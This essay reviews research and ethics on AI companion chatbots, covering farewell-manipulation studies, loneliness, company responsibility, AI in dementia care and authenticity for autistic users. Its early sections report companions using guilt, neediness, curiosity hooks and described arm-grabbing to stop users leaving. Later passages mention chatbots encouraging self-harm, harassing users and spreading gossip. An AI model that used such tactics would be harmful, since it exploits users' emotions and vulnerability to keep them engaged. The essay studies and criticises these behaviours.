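The end of a conversation is a good place to look for exploitation, because the user has just made clear that she wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

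They then tested how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, although the abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells". In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers classified the replies. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31 per cent. The abstract gives 43 per cent, which does not match these results. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

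The audit shows that such replies are common even after a very short conversation, but not that anyone planned them. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of clingy goodbyes, and users create many of the characters on Character.AI. Still, the result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to find out whether the replies work. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie, then had to choose and send a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

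| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to tell | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 41.7 | 0.93 |

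Every manipulative answer kept people chatting longer than the plain farewell did. Participants were randomly assigned an answer, so this is strong evidence that the answers caused the difference. The evidence on why they worked is weaker, since it depends on how participants later rated their feelings. Those ratings suggest that curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and that anger led people to send more messages in all five manipulative groups. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain any of the difference.

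The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent were polite. One person whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to stop using an app, especially if the language was needy or coercive, so companies that use them may lose users.

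All the participants knew that Jessie was an AI, and they stayed anyway. A fictionalist can easily explain this, because politely answering a character's plea is an ordinary move in the game, but the time people spent on it was real. The effect was small in absolute terms, at less than a minute and a half even for the hint. The participants were paid strangers who said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore its pleas.

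### Loneliness and dependence

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, are much more critical than Krueger. They argue that people who use chatbots as friends risk becoming addicted, losing social and moral skills, and losing the motivation to seek out other people. Because companies profit from this, Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne count chatbot friends as hostile scaffolding, much like Timms and Spurrett's casinos. Krueger and Osler think the profit motive could spoil a useful tool, and they recommend deathbots only for some mourners, as one tool among many. The profit motive is central to Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne's argument, and their conclusion needs more evidence because it covers chatbot friendship in general.

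The goodbye experiment supports the part about companies by showing that emotional appeals can keep users engaged somewhat longer. It does not show lasting harm, and De Freitas had earlier found, with other colleagues, that AI companions reduce loneliness about as much as interacting with a person does, mainly because users feel heard. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) sets this finding beside two objections. Jacobs argues that companions reproduce loneliness in a digital form instead of reducing it sustainably, and Muldoon and Parke use the term "cruel companionship" for apps that exploit lonely people to keep them engaged.

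In part of the earlier research, 314 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Controlled experiments of that length can show that chatting relieves loneliness in the short term, but not whether the relief lasts for a year or whether people ring their friends less often in the meantime.

Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues, at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, studied people who already used chatbots. Because people may misreport what they talk about, the researchers used language models to identify the topics in users' chat histories, and compared the results with users' ratings of their own well-being. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports lower well-being among users who chatted more often, disclosed more personal information and had fewer human relationships. These habits worry Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne, and the study observed them outside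 the laboratory. But the study is correlational. Confiding in a chatbot may make people unhappy, unhappy people may confide in chatbots more, or something else, such as a bereavement, may cause both. Asking a random half of heavy users to cut back for some months would be a much better test of whether heavy use lowers well-being.

The findings are compatible, because talking to a chatbot could cheer a lonely person up this evening but leave her lonelier next year if it replaces seeing friends. Scientific American reports an emerging view among researchers that a companion can help or harm depending on the person, how they use it and the software itself. If so, Krueger and Osler's modest claim about some mourners is safer than a verdict on chatbot friends in general. The gap between Flourish and PolyBuzz also suggests that the software makes a considerable difference.

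## What designers, companies and regulators owe users

Krueger and Osler state in the abstract of their 2019 paper that "no one individual or agent is responsible" for the internet's content or its emotional effects. Twenty pages later, they write that big corporations design platforms to be addictive and to sell things. These claims seem to conflict, because if nobody is responsible for how Instagram makes people feel, it is hard to see what its owner has done wrong.

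### Content, design and effects

Part of the trouble is that people can be responsible for different things. Krueger and Osler describe how mourners use the Facebook pages of the dead to help control how strong their grief is and how long it lasts. They look through old comments and pictures, or post a birthday message knowing that others will reply. The page may upset them at first and comfort them later.

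Suppose Facebook puts an old photograph of a dead man at the top of his mother's feed on the morning of his funeral, and she breaks down. The friend who posted it years ago is responsible for the content, and Facebook is responsible for the design that moved it to the top. Responsibility for the effect depends on what each could have foreseen. The friend could not have foreseen this when posting the picture. Facebook may not have known about the funeral, but it can easily foresee that old pictures of the dead will hurt some people, and it can let users turn the feature off.

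This removes most of the tension, because a company can be responsible for what it builds even though nobody is responsible for the internet as a whole. Krueger and Osler's wording still needs correcting, since they deny that anyone is responsible for either the content or its emotional effects. A company can be responsible for the foreseeable effects of its own design without being responsible for the effects of everyone else's.

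The division works less well when several products cause an effect together. Stella's watch shows her work emails, her phone connects her with friends and her television keeps her up late. If she sleeps badly, each company can truthfully say that its product alone would not have kept her awake. Krueger and Osler suggest studying how people "toggle" between platforms. Responsibility is hardest to assign here because nobody designed the combination. Her employer, who decides whether staff must answer emails at night, may be more responsible than any of the technology companies.

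Chatbots can also produce harmful content that no person wrote. In *AI Gossip*, Krueger and Osler discuss chatbots that pass rumours about people to other chatbots. They call this gossip "feral" because it lacks some of the constraints on human gossip, and it can spread without any user noticing. The resulting harm is social and affects people's lives online and offline. If anyone is responsible for such a rumour, it must be whoever built or deployed the chatbots. The victim may never have used a chatbot, so companies have obligations to more people than their customers.

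### Control after release

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case against companies. They accept chatbot fictionalism and ask who is to blame when make-believe leads to harm. The title alludes to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. Reports of more suicides among young men followed the novel's publication.

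Under their modest standard of blame, people are morally responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen that their actions would contribute to it and could have taken steps to prevent it. Goethe chose every word of his novel, but once it was published he could neither alter the copies people had nor see how they were reading them. Makers of online games can do more. Riot Games, for instance, built systems to detect abusive behaviour among players of *League of Legends* and intervene.

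A chatbot company controls less of the text than Goethe did, because its users write half of the conversation. One woman, Ayrin, set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and gave him a personality, but the chatbot introduced two other lovers into the story. But the company can monitor conversations as they happen and change the chatbot at any time. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the company is responsible for the general kinds of harm it can foresee, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user to harm himself, even though it cannot predict each reply.

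Voinea and colleagues also blame companies for what they call "leaky" fiction. A novel has chapters and an ending, whereas a companion is always available in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers earlier conversations and may tell the user that it missed her. They think this design makes it harder to separate the fiction from real life, especially for children and other vulnerable users. They infer that companies design companions this way deliberately because they profit from keeping people engaged.

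The argument from control is the stronger of the two. Ayrin says she doesn't believe Leo is real but his effects on her life are, and the participants in the goodbye study stayed although they knew they were talking to an AI. If people who keep fiction and reality apart can still come to harm, the leak cannot be the whole explanation. Voinea and colleagues include disclaimers among their proposed remedies, but these will do little for such people. Their proposals to show users how long they have spent chatting, and to limit memory and personalisation, look more useful. Krueger and Roberts's theory would explain why limiting memory might help, since they think a chatbot that remembers is easier to imagine as having a life of its own.

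Voinea and colleagues can answer the objection that a duty based on foresight rewards companies for not looking for risks, because some risks are foreseeable from the design alone. A company that builds a chatbot to remember and flatter people does not need to read their messages to know that some will become attached to it. Monitoring users for distress also has drawbacks, since the company has to analyse conversations they think of as private and could use the same information to keep them online.

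Replika's removal of its erotic features in 2023 shows that this control can be hard to use well. Voinea and colleagues cite the removal as an example of a company acting when some of its chatbots were sexually harassing users, but the same update also damaged a relationship that Lily Rose's partner valued. A setting for each user might have stopped the harassment without affecting him, and a company that can change everyone's companion at once should at least look for such a solution first.

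Voinea and colleagues argue that if AI companions keep causing grave harm despite serious efforts to prevent it, the company may have to restrict them or take them off the market. Their paper opens with two suicides and a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth, each involving a chatbot. These cases do not show how often chatbots cause such harm, or whether the same people would have come to harm without them. A company would need evidence on both to decide whether to withdraw a product.

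### What Krueger recommends

Krueger's own advice is more modest, and most of it is for people other than designers.

| Work | For whom | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and Osler on the internet (2019) | Researchers | Compare how different platforms affect feelings | Each platform has its own design |
| Osler and Krueger on pro-anorexia communities (2021) | Clinicians | Build trust before trying to draw a patient away | A ban may convince her that outsiders do not understand |
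| Krueger and Osler on deathbots (2022) | Mourners | Treat a deathbot as one tool among many | It can restore some shared habits but cannot replace the person |
| Krueger on dementia care (2025) | Carers | Explore AI as a means of non-dominating care | People with dementia still form values of their own |
| Krueger on dementia care (2025) | Philosophers | Join the discussion about how to use AI | Its uses should be just and beneficial |

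Krueger and his co-authors also warn about what companies might do, such as profit from prolonged grief. These warnings imply that companies should not design products in this way, but they don't provide a standard that a designer could follow.

Krueger's 2024 talk in Oslo was to end with what fictionalism means for design and ethics. The abstract makes no specific recommendation, but it says fictionalism can explain people's feelings for chatbots without implying that we must treat chatbots as moral subjects. If that is right, designers have obligations to the people a chatbot affects and not to the chatbot, and deleting a companion would be wrong only because of its effect on those people.

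Krueger says little about regulation, and none of the advice in the table calls for a law. Two existing laws address some of his concerns, though he proposed neither. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take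 a break. The European ban is about distorted decisions, so it would be hard to apply to a filter that slowly makes Stella insecure. California's disclosure rule corrects a mistake that, according to fictionalism, most users do not make. The reminder to take a break is closer to Krueger's worry about overreliance.

### A home for someone with dementia

Krueger's most constructive proposal is the AI-equipped home in *Home as Mind*. It would use "AI extenders", Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo's term for AI tools that add to a person's abilities. These tools would help the resident with safety, comfort, memory, mood and contact with other people. Krueger argues in the abstract that because they keep adapting to the resident, they could become a closer and more lasting part of her life than a notebook can.

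This is almost the opposite of the advice to limit memory and personalisation. A home that kept no record of its resident's habits would be useless to her. The two positions are compatible if personalisation is dangerous mainly when it serves someone other than the user, as when a company uses what it knows about a lonely person to keep her chatting. In that case, designers should ask what the system uses the information for, as well as how much it collects.

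The resident is supposed to benefit, chiefly by living at home for longer. Her family and the care services may benefit too, and their interests will often match hers, though a lonely resident might be happier in a care home among other people. The company selling the system has its own interests, and Krueger says there are many reasons to be wary of tech companies' motives. He also worries about privacy, security, error, autonomy, social isolation and bias in how the technology reaches people. The abstract says these worries need further discussion. The closest he comes to a safeguard is the requirement that care be non-dominating.

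That requirement can be tested on someone who can neither readily agree to the system nor leave it. Imagine a woman with advanced dementia whose son has installed such a system. Every evening she goes to the front door to collect her children from school, although they grew up long ago. The system learns that she sits down again if it plays songs from her youth as she approaches the door.

This is emotional scaffolding, but it also steers her feelings in a way that bypasses her judgement. Carter (2021) defends some interventions of this kind in *The Indirect Approach*. She notes that carers often shape a person's surroundings in ways that would infantilise other adults. Under the political theories she discusses, interfering with someone's choices can be justified if it tracks that person's interests and does not lead to a relationship of domination. The songs might well meet both conditions.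 They may keep her from walking into traffic, and they are kinder than a locked door.

But suppose the system also plays them at noon because her son has asked for fewer alerts, even though her neighbour would happily walk with her then. She sits down just as she does in the evening, and the system records another success. It cannot distinguish the two cases from its data unless someone has told it what she wants from her day. A person who knows her and does not profit from the system should therefore be able to see what it does and stop it.

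Her own agreement is harder to secure. White and colleagues describe smart environments as operating without an explicit interface or any deliberate action by the user, so she may never get a chance to refuse. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) adds that people with dementia may come to depend on others to interpret and act on the algorithms' output. It would help if she had set limits while she was still able to, such as ruling out cameras in the bedroom, but those limits would not be enough if people with dementia go on forming values of their own, as Krueger and Carter believe. If she now turns off the speaker or covers it with a towel, the system and her carers should treat that as a refusal, regardless of what she signed five years ago.

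Protecting her too much is also a danger. Alzheimer Europe (2026) argues that protection from fraud and harm must consider a person's circumstances and social context as well as her cognitive decline. A heading in its discussion paper includes the plea "don't wrap me in cotton wool". Sometimes she may have a reason to be upset, and her son ought to hear about it. A system that kept her calm all day could hide that reason and still be easy to mistake for good care.

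### Sounding like oneself

Krueger also examines AI and personal values in *AI and extended authenticity*, using autism as a case study. PhilPeople's *Department of Sociology, Philosophy and Anthropology* page lists the paper as forthcoming in the journal *AI and Society*. *I use ChatGPT to humanize my words* (2026), a study by other researchers, shows why authenticity is a pressing issue for autistic users. Participants used ChatGPT to organise tasks, manage emotions, affirm their autistic identity and translate between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. The researchers found that the same capabilities could reinforce delusional thinking and lead to "automated masking", where masking means hiding autistic traits to fit in.

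Even people who freely choose a technology can find it hard to stop using it. An autistic employee might start running her emails through ChatGPT because colleagues find her too blunt. They like the new emails and come to expect them. Unlike the woman with dementia, she understands the tool and chose it freely, but if she stops, her colleagues may think she has become rude. By helping her meet their expectations, the software has also made those expectations harder for her to challenge.

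A designer could help a little, for instance by letting her ask for a clearer message that keeps her own tone. Her employer could help more by accepting blunt emails. Carter's question about whose interests an intervention serves also applies here, because the rewritten emails may serve her colleagues' comfort more than her own ends. But she may sincerely prefer them, and an outsider who insisted that the blunt version was the authentic one would also be overriding her judgement.

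### When a companion's owner changes

Suppose the company behind a companion app goes bankrupt and sells the app to another company. The service keeps running and the buyer receives users' old conversations, but the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

Krueger and his co-authors have not proposed rules for such a sale, so what follows applies their ideas to it. One is the obsolete affordance, a term from the title of a 2026 chapter by Osler, Roberts and Krueger, *Lonely Objects and Obsolete Affordances*. An affordance is something an object lets a person do, as a chair lets her sit. When a companion service closes, its user still has her phone and the habit of picking it up at bedtime, but she can no longer have the conversation it used to offer. Krueger and Osler describe a similar loss when someone is shut out of a group chat. She loses part of her social world and a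 trusted means of managing her feelings, which she may have relied on to cope with this kind of disappointment.

Companies therefore owe users a readable copy of their conversations and enough notice of a closure to make other arrangements, but they cannot owe users a companion for ever. A bankrupt company may have no money to run the service for another month, so companies have to plan for closure while they are still solvent, perhaps by setting aside the cost of winding down.

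A sale raises a different problem, because users can trust a companion without having any opinion about its owner. A buyer can acquire that trust, along with chat records showing what comforts and upsets each user, without having earned either. Asking users to consent again is a weak safeguard, since someone attached to the companion may agree to almost anything if refusing means losing it. It would be better to let the buyer use the old conversations to continue the service, but not to target advertising or work out how to keep a particular person talking.

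Excluding under-18s protects their privacy, but it may also cut a teenager off from something she confides in every night. If the company has good reason to end these accounts, it should do so gradually, help her find people to talk to, and not use her last weeks on the service to sell her another app.

The woman with dementia would be in a worse position if the company that ran her home failed. She could not read the notice or use a file of her data, and one evening the songs would not play. Her carers would need to know beforehand which tasks the system had been doing, and somebody would have to be able to take them over. One contributor to Alzheimer Europe's discussion paper plans to walk to a neighbour's house when all the technology fails, where there will be another human being even if the neighbour can't fix anything.
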